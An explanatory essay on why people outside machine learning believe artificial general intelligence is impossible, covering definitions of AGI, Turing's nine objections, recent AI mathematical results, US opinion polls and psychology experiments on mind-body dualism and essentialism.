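# Why people outside machine learning believe AGI is impossible, and how analogies are used to dispute it

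## The claim that machines cannot match human intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of human intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Many people who do not work on AI believe that nobody ever will, and a good number of them think this is too obvious to need an argument. Both sides argue largely by analogy. Doubters compare computers to calculators or parrots, and AI researchers compare the doubters to people who said heavier-than-air machines would never fly.

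People define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, measured with tests that psychologists give to people, and leaves out physical skills. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57%; both models are now out of date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, sets the bar at "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition because a standard limited to humans and cognitive tasks is not really general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point in any such definition, because people differ so much in schooling, culture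 and tools. This is a fair criticism of AGI as a formal concept, but in an argument about whether AGI is possible it matters mostly at the edges. Someone who wants a machine to equal the best human in every field at once can keep denying AGI long after someone who asks only for a well-educated adult has stopped.

A common reason for denying that machines can match human intelligence is that a computer only follows its instructions. In older programming, a person works out the procedure and writes it down. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes asking a human how he does a job, then translating his answer into a table of instructions. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, worked in roughly this way, using rules of thumb supplied by its makers. In machine learning, engineers instead set up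 a program with a great many adjustable numbers, whose output is useless at first. They feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the wanted one, shift each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The Perceptron, also from the 1950s, learned this way on a small scale. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes how it learned to give the same signal for every picture of one class. Nobody writes the rules that a trained system ends up following, and mostly nobody can read them off the numbers. The objection that a computer only follows its instructions is therefore true of the training procedure but tells us very little about the trained system.

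### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "A computer will never really think the way a person does" can express several different claims. If the speaker stresses "never", she may mean that no machine of any design could be an AGI, even in principle. If she stresses "computer", she may be ruling out only digital computers and leaving room for some other device, such as an analog one or one grown from cells. She may be thinking of the chatbot on her phone and mean that present methods will not lead to AGI. She may be using "never" loosely, to mean that AGI will not come soon. Or she may be stressing "really", and would accept that a machine might do all the work of a mind while denying that it would think or feel anything.

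In conversation, people often switch between these five claims without noticing. Suppose someone starts with a silly mistake her chatbot made, which is evidence about present methods. A friend shows her a newer model that gets it right. She replies that the real thing is still centuries off and, when he mentions some forecasts, that whatever the machine does, it won't understand what it is doing. She goes home as sure as before that no machine could ever match a person. Each of her replies is reasonable, but nothing in the exchange bore on that conclusion. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they watch a machine prove a theorem and conclude that it thinks, which is a claim about minds rather than performance, or that AGI has arrived, which is a claim about all tasks rather than one.

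Different versions of the claim need different evidence. Repeated failures cannot show that machines are unable in principle to match human intelligence, since the next design might work, and a single success would refute the claim. Defending it requires an argument that human minds have something no constructed thing could have. It also requires a definition of "machine". Turing noticed that engineers might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which nobody would want to call building a thinking machine, so he allowed only digital computers in his test. The claim is harder to defend for anyone who accepts that the brain works by physical means, because nature has then already produced one physical device with general intelligence, and they have to argue that people cannot make another of any kind.

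The claim that digital computers in particular cannot match human intelligence would gain support if someone discovered a process that intelligence requires and that no digital computer could imitate closely enough. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about consciousness. A person can believe that the right computation produces consciousness and still deny that digital machines can be conscious, because they think the computation has to be analog.

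Claims about present methods are the easiest to test. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. This is the right kind of evidence for such a claim, although it dates quickly. Many people inside the field hold some version of this claim, including Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who have argued that particular algorithms lack something crucial. Campero and colleagues observe that such criticism can be read in two ways. A pessimist takes it as a sign that every digital approach will have similar limits, while an optimist takes it as a pointer to the approach that will work. The criticism alone doesn't show which reading is right. To conclude that no method will work, the pessimist must also assume that future methods will inherit the faults of present ones, and people seldom state or defend that premise.

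The claim that machines will not match human intelligence soon is based on rates of progress and the record of past forecasts. That record gives doubters some support. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described AI as a field of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and Chauvet finds the same pattern in later decades.

No test of performance can settle the last claim, that a machine could perform as well as a person without thinking or being conscious. Supporting it requires a theory of what thinking or consciousness is, or an argument such as the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. The claim is compatible with AGI as defined above, since that definition concerns what a system can do, but many people who hold it would still say they think AGI is impossible.

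### Turing's nine objections

Turing compiled the first catalogue of these beliefs. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He then addressed nine objections.

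1. Theological. Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to humans and not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this restricts God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and the same goes for a machine.
2. "Heads in the sand". Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist. Turing judged that this called for consolation more than refutation.
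3. Mathematical. Gödel's theorem and related results show that for any given machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing answered that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all of them.
4. Consciousness. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this makes it impossible to know that other people think; we normally follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks".
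5. Disabilities. A machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Turing thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and very short of memory.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines surprised him constantly, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often not know what was going on inside it.
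7. Continuity. The nervous system varies smoothly, whereas a digital computer jumps between separate states. Turing answered that a digital machine could still give the right sort of answers, with about the right frequencies, and the interrogator could not exploit the difference.
8. Informality. No set of rules can say what a person should do in every circumstance, so people are not machines. Turing distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws of nature that govern their bodies. The absence of complete rules of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws.
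9. Extrasensory perception. A telepathic human could beat the machine at guessing cards. Turing, who believed the statistical evidence for telepathy, called this argument "quite a strong one" and suggested a telepathy-proof room.

Turing's replies vary in strength. He answered the theological objection in theological terms but accepted none of its premises, so his reply is unlikely to persuade a believer. His reply about continuity shows at most that a digital machine might pass his game, which will not satisfy someone who cares about what happens inside the machine. His reply about disabilities has lasted best because it explains the belief as well as disputing it. He remarked that people usually offer no support for claims about what machines cannot do, and argued that they infer what machines must be like from the machines they have seen, largely without noticing.

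Turing also admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view, and he offered analogies instead. One compares the mind to an onion. We strip off each operation that we can explain mechanically, expecting to find the real mind underneath, but we may end with a skin that has nothing in it. He called these passages "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Who counts as an outsider

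Turing was writing for educated doubters. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who called it "propaganda" meant to make philosophers, mathematicians and scientists take intelligent machines seriously. Here, an outsider is anyone who does not build or study AI systems professionally, whether a bus driver who has rarely thought about the question or a philosopher like Dreyfus who spent decades on it. Outsiders can still be experts on related subjects. Jefferson knew more about brains than any programmer of the time, and a philosopher may well be better placed than an engineer to judge whether a machine could be conscious. Practitioners are better placed to judge what present methods can do.

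### What AI does in December 2026

AI systems now write prose and software, and in the past few months they have settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to press coverage summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed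 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that OpenAI announced in September that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In December OpenAI's AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, calls it the last great problem of geometric topology. OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which has a Lean version. The other builds on Morrison's earlier research and has not yet been written in Lean.

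This evidence bears most directly on the claim that machines will not match human intelligence soon. On August 12, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related question but could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof a hundred days later. Other abilities may not arrive as quickly. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a checker can mark each attempt right or wrong, and no comparable check exists for raising a child or calming a quarrel.

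Present methods have produced original mathematics, so those who held that they never could were mistaken, and "do something really new" no longer belongs on the list of disabilities. Whether the same methods can cover the full range of human intellectual tasks remains open. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason, a point that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses. His objection applies less to a theorem that nobody had proved, since no training data contained the answer, but it is still a fair warning against assuming that success at one kind of task will extend to all of them.

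People who make the two stronger claims, about digital computers and about machines of any design, lose mathematical insight as a favourite example. It had long been a leading candidate for the ability that computers must lack, and the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on it. They can still point to a different ability, or argue that even a machine that proves theorems is bound by limits that people escape. The view that a machine might perform as well as a person without thinking is unaffected, because Lean checks only the proof and not the system that wrote it.

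## How many people hold the belief, and how firmly

In a 2025 survey of 1,770 US adults, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 64% thought it likely that "AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can". The polling company YouGov ran the survey for the news site Yahoo between October 23 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Respondents had to say how likely each of five predictions was to "come true at some point in the future", and they could not answer "not sure".

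| Prediction (shortened) | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| AI will perform any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
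| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% |

At least 25% of the sample must have called both predictions likely, since 61% and 64% add up to 125%. (About a dozen people skipped each item, which changes the result by a point at most.) The true share could be as high as 61%, and it would be about 39% if answers to the two predictions were unrelated. YouGov's tables break down the answers by age, sex, race, party, income and past vote, but not by how people answered the other prediction, so the exact share can't be calculated from them.

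### Whether the two answers conflict

Someone can believe both predictions without contradiction. They may expect AI to match people but not surpass them, perhaps because it learns from what people have written. Or they may doubt only that a machine would really think, whatever work it did. Neither view rules out AGI, so the 61% is a poor measure of how many people deny it. A better measure is the 36% who thought it unlikely that AI would ever perform any intellectual task a human can, because that ability is close to the usual definition of AGI.

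Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. Sixty-three percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% gave this answer while also expecting AI never to surpass human intelligence. It seems doubtful that a quarter of American adults had worked out how both could be true. People can lose control of things that have no intelligence, such as wildfires, but the prediction attributed the loss of control to AI's intellect.

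A more mundane explanation is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. All five predictions won a majority, including those about curing cancer and the destruction of humanity. People also use "likely" loosely, for anything they can easily imagine happening. And because these questions had no "not sure" option, anyone without an opinion had to pick a side. YouGov did offer that option on other questions in the same survey, and 17% chose it when asked whether AI would be good or bad for their own lives, and 13% when asked the same about humanity as a whole.

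Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it "very likely" that AI would never surpass human intelligence (29% against 19%), but they were also more likely to call it "very likely" that AI would do any intellectual task (24% against 19%). This is further evidence that some respondents did not see the two predictions as opposites, but it is weak, because the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

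On both predictions, about two thirds of the sample avoided the strong answers and chose "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", which are natural choices for someone who has not thought much about the question.

In an earlier poll, on April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults the opposite question, how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". The six answer options received 27%, 30%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 15%. If they follow the order YouGov used for Yahoo, from likely to unlikely with the undecided last, then 57% thought it likely, 15% were undecided, and at most 29% thought it unlikely.

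In 2023 a majority expected AI to become more intelligent than people, and in 2025 a slightly larger majority expected that it never would. The simpler explanation is that both times a majority agreed with the statement they were given. Americans may instead have become much less confident in AI's prospects over two and a half years in which AI improved enormously, but other polls from part of that period, discussed below, suggest the opposite.

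Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found that the wording and the choice of answers affected those results too. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between being more excited and more concerned about AI, 37% chose it. Even so, more people were negative about AI than positive in all five surveys. On whether AI can surpass people, by contrast, the majority opinion changes with the wording. Americans seem to have more settled feelings about whether they like AI than about what it will be able to do.

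### How people rate AI against humans now

Asking about the present avoids some of these problems, because people can draw on what they have seen. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 US adult citizens, conducted from July 16 to 20, 2026, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The remaining 13% chose none of these. The margin of error was about 4 points, so "better" and "worse" were effectively tied.

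People who answered "worse" may still believe AGI is possible, since they may expect AI to overtake people next year. But 58% thought that AI already thinks at least as well as the average person, and it would be odd for them to believe that no machine ever could. They could still deny that AGI is possible by arguing that thinking well is not the same as being able to do everything, and the breakdown by type of question shows where they might see limits. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse. On creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse.

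People who said they use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three than people who said they rarely or never use it. The poll cannot show whether using AI changes people's minds or whether people who think well of it use it more.

These ratings are not very precise. In YouGov's poll, AI's lead over the average college professor (1 point) was nearly the same as over the average person (4 points), although it led the average high school student by 27. Respondents put AI ahead of Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of only 4 over the average person, given how many Americans belong to one party or the other. When 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden, some were evidently giving their opinion of Trump or Biden.

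Even so, when asked whether they or AI think better, more respondents chose AI than chose themselves. They also compared AI with 13 other named people, and only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead of it, by 27% to 23%.

### What has changed since 2021

The most direct evidence of a trend comes from the sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena, both at Stony Brook University. They asked Americans whether it is possible to build a computer system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. According to the university's summary, *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), they surveyed nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and another group of nearly 500 in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Belief that AGI is achievable was stronger in 2023, and the difference was statistically significant.

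Jones and Skiena recruited the 2021 sample through Google Surveys, which Google then shut down, but the 2023 sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Prolific users may be more at home with computers than the people Google reached, and that alone could make them more likely to believe in AGI. The other results are slightly reassuring. Support for building AGI did not change significantly, and opposition to giving it human rights grew. If the second sample were simply keener on technology, its answers would probably have been more favourable to AI on all of these questions.

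Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on surveys, run with Bentley University, that asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks worse than people, about as well, or better. The share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Nearly all of those points went to "about as well". The share answering "better" rose only for homework help, from 26% to 29%. For hiring recommendations, the share answering "worse" barely changed. Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years.

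That seems to conflict with the July poll, in which respondents rated AI as equal to the average person or slightly better. The results probably differ because Gallup asked about jobs and YouGov asked about thinking. Someone can be impressed by a chatbot's answers and still prefer a human doctor, because a doctor examines patients and is accountable for mistakes.

Five to seven points in three years is a small shift for a period in which AI changed so much. People came to think AI more capable, but they didn't come to like it more. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That year, 79% also expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. It would be a mistake to read hostility to AI as disbelief in it, since a person who expects AI to take her job must think it quite capable.

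### The gap between the public and insiders

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

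*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees from all departments. Both groups said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question, from the percentages. The published share of the public who expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 39%, which falls to between 31% and 34% when the "don't know" answers are included. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the published figure rose to 44%.

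The remaining adults did not all believe AGI is impossible, because someone who expects the discovery in 2035 would have given the same answer as someone who thinks it will never happen.

The public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could do already. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But the groups disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. The researchers suggest this is because they have had different experiences of AI, which is plausible, since Anthropic's employees use the newest models every day. But the employees also chose to work at an AI company, and many presumably stand to gain if it succeeds. A survey like this cannot separate what they know from what they were disposed to believe before they joined.

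A panel with less at stake gives more cautious answers. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked the experts and superforecasters about AGI, using a demanding definition. A commercially available system would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

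The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance of it happening by 2039 and a three in four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is far from what the survey at Anthropic found, although the two surveys asked about different achievements. The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and systems that the panel cannot agree about, so it doesn't measure how many experts think AGI is impossible.

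The institute did not publish a forecast from the public of when AGI will arrive, but it asked all three groups about software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. When the survey opened, the record was an hour and a half. The median member of the public predicted that it would reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, the median expert 3.4 and the median superforecaster 3.5. The groups differed more on when AI would reach eight hours. Superforecasters expected this in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

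The public's two medians imply that progress will nearly stop. The public expected going from 3 hours to 8, less than one and a half doublings, to take about ten years. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the record of three weeks earlier. Anthropic's surveys showed the same pattern, in which ordinary people have a fairly accurate picture of what AI does now but expect it to stay much the same for longer than insiders do.

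The public's expectations are also slow to change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Over those nine months, the average superforecaster's rating rose by 0.39 of a level and the average expert's by 0.20, while the public's moved by 0.07.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result supports his view, but he lists himself among those who underestimated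 progress. His comparison covers only the speed of progress, not whether there are human abilities that AI will never match.

### How common firm denial is

When YouGov asked American adults in October 2025 whether AI would ever perform any intellectual task a human can, 10% answered "not likely at all", the answer closest to firm denial. In the 2023 poll, if its answers are read the same way as before, at most 9% gave the firmest denial that AI would become more intelligent than people. A larger share, 22%, called it "very likely" that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but some of them may expect AI to match it, which would be AGI.

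Even the 10% who answered "not likely at all" probably include people who do not think AGI is impossible in principle, such as those who expect governments to ban it or investors to run out of money first. On the other hand, agreement bias inflates support for any prediction, so some people who think AGI is impossible may have answered "somewhat likely" out of politeness or haste. A fair estimate is that between one in ten and one in five American adults firmly reject the idea that AI will match people intellectually.

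Milder doubt is more common. Another 26% said in 2025 that it was "not very likely" that AI would ever do any intellectual task a human can. When pollsters let people say that they don't know, between one in eight and one in five usually do, and many of the "somewhat" answers in the Yahoo survey must have come from people who had no more of a view. A randomly chosen doubter is therefore more likely to have a loose impression than a conviction. None of these pollsters asked people why they answered as they did.

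All of these figures describe Americans. Anthropic also collected answers to a shortened version of its questions from 23,075 people in 146 countries, but they were visitors to its website who chose to take a quiz about AI, so they don't represent the populations of those countries. Firm denial may be much more or much less common in places with different religious traditions or less contact with AI.

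## The intuition that minds are separate from bodies

Turing noticed that people who say machines cannot think usually offer no support for the claim. Some may not have reached it by reasoning. Psychologists have studied two habits of thought that could make the claim feel obvious. Intuitive dualism is the unreflective tendency to treat the mind as separate from the body. It helps audiences follow a film in which a teenager wakes up in an adult's body. Psychological essentialism is the tendency to think that a thing has a hidden nature that makes it what it is. If someone paints a raccoon to look like a skunk, most people will say it is still a raccoon, even if they don't know what makes it one.

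Neither habit has anything to do with computers. To conclude from either one that a machine could not think, people need further premises, which they seldom notice they are using.

### How each intuition leads to the conclusion

Starting from dualism, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The mind is something other than the body, and it is the mind that thinks.
2. Engineers can only build bodies, because all they do is arrange matter.
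3. So nothing they build has a mind.
4. So nothing they build can think.

The third step does not follow from the first two without the premise that a mind never comes to occupy a body that people have made. But a baby's body also grows by physical processes, and dualists agree that a mind comes to occupy it. They need a reason why this can happen in a womb but not in a factory. Religious teaching about souls can supply one, but the intuition alone doesn't. If "think" means doing intellectual work, the fourth step also depends on the unstated premise that only a mind can do that work. A dualist can consistently believe that a machine with no mind will one day do everything an accountant does.

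The route from essentialism is different:

1. People have an inner nature, and their thinking comes from it.
2. A machine has the inner nature of a machine, however it looks or behaves.
3. So whatever a machine does, it is not thinking.

This argument depends on the premise that only things with one kind of nature can think. Only bees make honey, but hearts and mechanical pumps both move blood. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like making honey or moving blood, and people who rely on the intuition assume it is like making honey. Essentialism also makes the belief hard to change, because people can always see a machine's better performance as a change in its appearance rather than its nature.

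### The duplicated hamster

In 2012 the psychologist Bruce Hood and his colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine with flashing lights that seemed to duplicate anything inside it. They put in a live hamster, told the children that it had a marble in its stomach, and had each child whisper his or her name to it. They then used sleight of hand to produce a second hamster. The children were more willing to believe that the copy shared the original's physical features than its memories.

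In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) adapted the idea for adults. In the first of eight studies, 98 people recruited online read about a device that scans an object down to every atom and builds an identical copy from basic chemical elements, with a 100% success rate. In the story, scientists use it to copy Jimmy, a laboratory hamster with six physical traits, including a limp, a scar and the flu, and six mental ones, such as fear of a cruel intern and a vivid memory of his sister. The copy is named Bert. Participants rated how far each trait applied to each hamster, on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" through "undecided" to "definitely yes".

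They gave Bert an average of 5.77 for the physical traits and 3.91 for the mental ones, but there was no such difference for Jimmy. If a hamster's fears and memories depend entirely on its brain, a perfect copy should be just as certain to have the fear as the limp.

Some participants evidently doubted the device, since they also rated Bert's physical traits lower than Jimmy's. Forstmann and Burgmer therefore looked separately at the roughly 30% who gave both hamsters the same physical ratings. Even they rated Bert's mental traits 1.15 points below Jimmy's.

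The remaining studies varied the story or the participants' state of mind. The table gives the gap between the average physical and mental ratings of the copied or teleported individual.

| What participants judged | Gap (physical minus mental) |
|---|---|
| Copied hamster with a name | 1.86 |
| Copied hamster without a name | 1.18 |
| Copied human scientist | 1.34 |
| Copied robot | −0.01 |
| Copied hamster, while remembering an easy code | 0.90 |
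| Copied hamster, while remembering a hard code | 1.77 |
| Copied hamster, after writing about careful reasoning (two studies) | 1.99 and 2.50 |
| Copied hamster, after writing about trusting intuition (two studies) | 3.46 and 3.39 |
| Teleported hamster, first study | 0.97 |
| Teleported hamster, rebuilt from new molecules | 0.85 |
| Teleported hamster, reassembled from its own molecules | 0.37 |

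The memory task tested whether dualism is people's first reaction, which they then correct using what they know about brains. If so, a distraction should interfere with the correction and widen the gap. Seventy-three people judged the hamster while remembering either "1234567" or "n63#m1Q", and the gap was about twice as wide for those with the harder code. In two other studies, German students first wrote about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. Those who wrote about intuition showed the wider gap both times. The samples were small, and the memory result was barely statistically significant (p = .047).

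In the teleportation studies, the device destroyed the original hamster, so participants had only one to consider. For some participants, the device built the new hamster from new material. For others, it took the original apart, sent its molecules down a pipe and reassembled them. Physically this should make no difference, because carbon atoms are interchangeable, but participants thought the hamster kept more of its mental traits when it kept its molecules. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people are "essentialistic dualists", who separate the mind from the body but also feel that part of the mind is tied to the particular matter the body is made of.

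The robot is the most relevant case for AI. In a pretest, only 23% of people said the robot had a mind, while 95% said the scientist did. Participants in the main study expected the copied robot to keep its computational abilities, such as solving a complex maths puzzle in under 10 milliseconds, just as much as its physical features. They seem to have attributed everything the robot could do to how it was built. That is close to the second step of the dualist argument, but they still credited the robot with computational abilities.

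These studies do not show that people think a manufactured thing must lack a mind. An average of 3.91 is almost exactly "undecided", and the copied scientist's mental traits averaged 4.92, which is on the "yes" side. A participant who doubted that Bert remembered Jimmy's sister may have thought that Bert had a mind of his own with little in it yet. A participant could also hesitate over that question without being a dualist, because Bert has never met the sister, and people don't normally say that someone remembers a person they have never met. The teleportation studies partly avoid this problem, and they still found a gap, though a smaller one. About a quarter of participants in the first of them gave the hamster top marks for both kinds of trait. Many people were at least open to Bert having a hamster's fears, even though a machine had assembled him from chemicals.

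### Two intuitions that compete

Dualists place a person's core in the mind, while essentialists tend to place it somewhere inside the body. Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues that dualism and essentialism are both "soft" biases, and that either can override the other depending on the situation. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?*, she asked people which of a person's psychological traits would appear in a replica of the body, and which would survive into an afterlife. They judged thoughts, such as knowing good from bad, less likely than sensations, actions and emotions to appear in the replica, but not less likely to survive into the afterlife, which fits dualism. They also expected apparently inborn knowledge, such as the difference between living and lifeless things, to survive death better than knowledge of the difference between Paris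 and London. Dualism doesn't explain that result, and Berent attributes it to essentialism.

The two biases have different implications for machines. If reasoning and knowledge seem the least bodily parts of the mind, the kind of body that does the reasoning should matter less. But someone who thinks of seeing and feeling as belonging to a living body will doubt that a silicon one can do either. A person with both biases might therefore accept that a machine is intelligent long before accepting that it can feel pain.

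Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tested whether people think experience needs the right kind of body. She used a story from philosophy about Mary, a neuroscientist who knows everything about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room until she sees a red rose. In Berent's earlier experiments, people judged this experience "transformative" and thought it would show up in a scan of Mary's brain. They did not think the same of Jack, a billiards champion who takes a course in the physics he had previously known only by feel. Her fifth experiment added two AI systems that go through changes matching Mary's and Jack's.

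The 28 people in the analysis rated only Mary's experience as transformative. Their ratings for Jack and both AI systems were near the neutral midpoint and did not differ reliably. This would be expected if people think experience requires a living body, but the evidence is weak. Berent reworded "seeing" and "knowledge" in the AI systems' stories to avoid making the systems sound human, so participants may have been responding to a flatter description. She also acknowledges that her experiments do not show that essentialism is the cause. When the change was learning physics, which is much closer to what AGI is about, people rated the human no higher than the machine.

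A larger survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), shows a similar pattern. In it, 975 American adults rated a selection of 26 things, from rocks to people, on two kinds of mental capacity. They gave AI systems low to moderate scores for planning and self-control, and the highest-rated system, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a chicken. For the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. The survey did not measure dualism or essentialism, though, and a simpler explanation is that a program that plays Diplomacy visibly makes plans, whereas nothing ChatGPT does looks much like being in pain.

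### Why a scientific education does not remove the intuition

A person can know that thinking happens in the brain and still have the dualist reaction. In one of their studies of students, Forstmann and Burgmer also measured participants' stated views with four statements, such as "Minds can exist independently of bodies", and with diagrams in which circles for mind and body overlapped to different degrees. The answers correlated only weakly with the hamster ratings (r = .22 and .17). Writing about intuition changed the hamster ratings but not the stated views. Answers to the four statements were not very consistent with one another, which would weaken any correlation, but people's stated views about minds seem to predict their first reactions poorly.

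The same thing happens with much less contentious subjects. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* describes an experiment in which Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked educated adults to judge whether statements were true. "Rocks are composed of matter" is both intuitively and scientifically true. "Fire is composed of matter" is scientifically true but seems false intuitively, because people don't intuitively think of fire as matter. People took longer to judge statements of the second kind. If their education had replaced the childhood theory, nothing would have slowed them down. Professional biologists in a hurry also fall back on the idea that plants are not alive. *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistakes as preschoolers about what is alive, even when they have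 plenty of time. Learning the science evidently does not erase the earlier belief, and people have to keep suppressing it.

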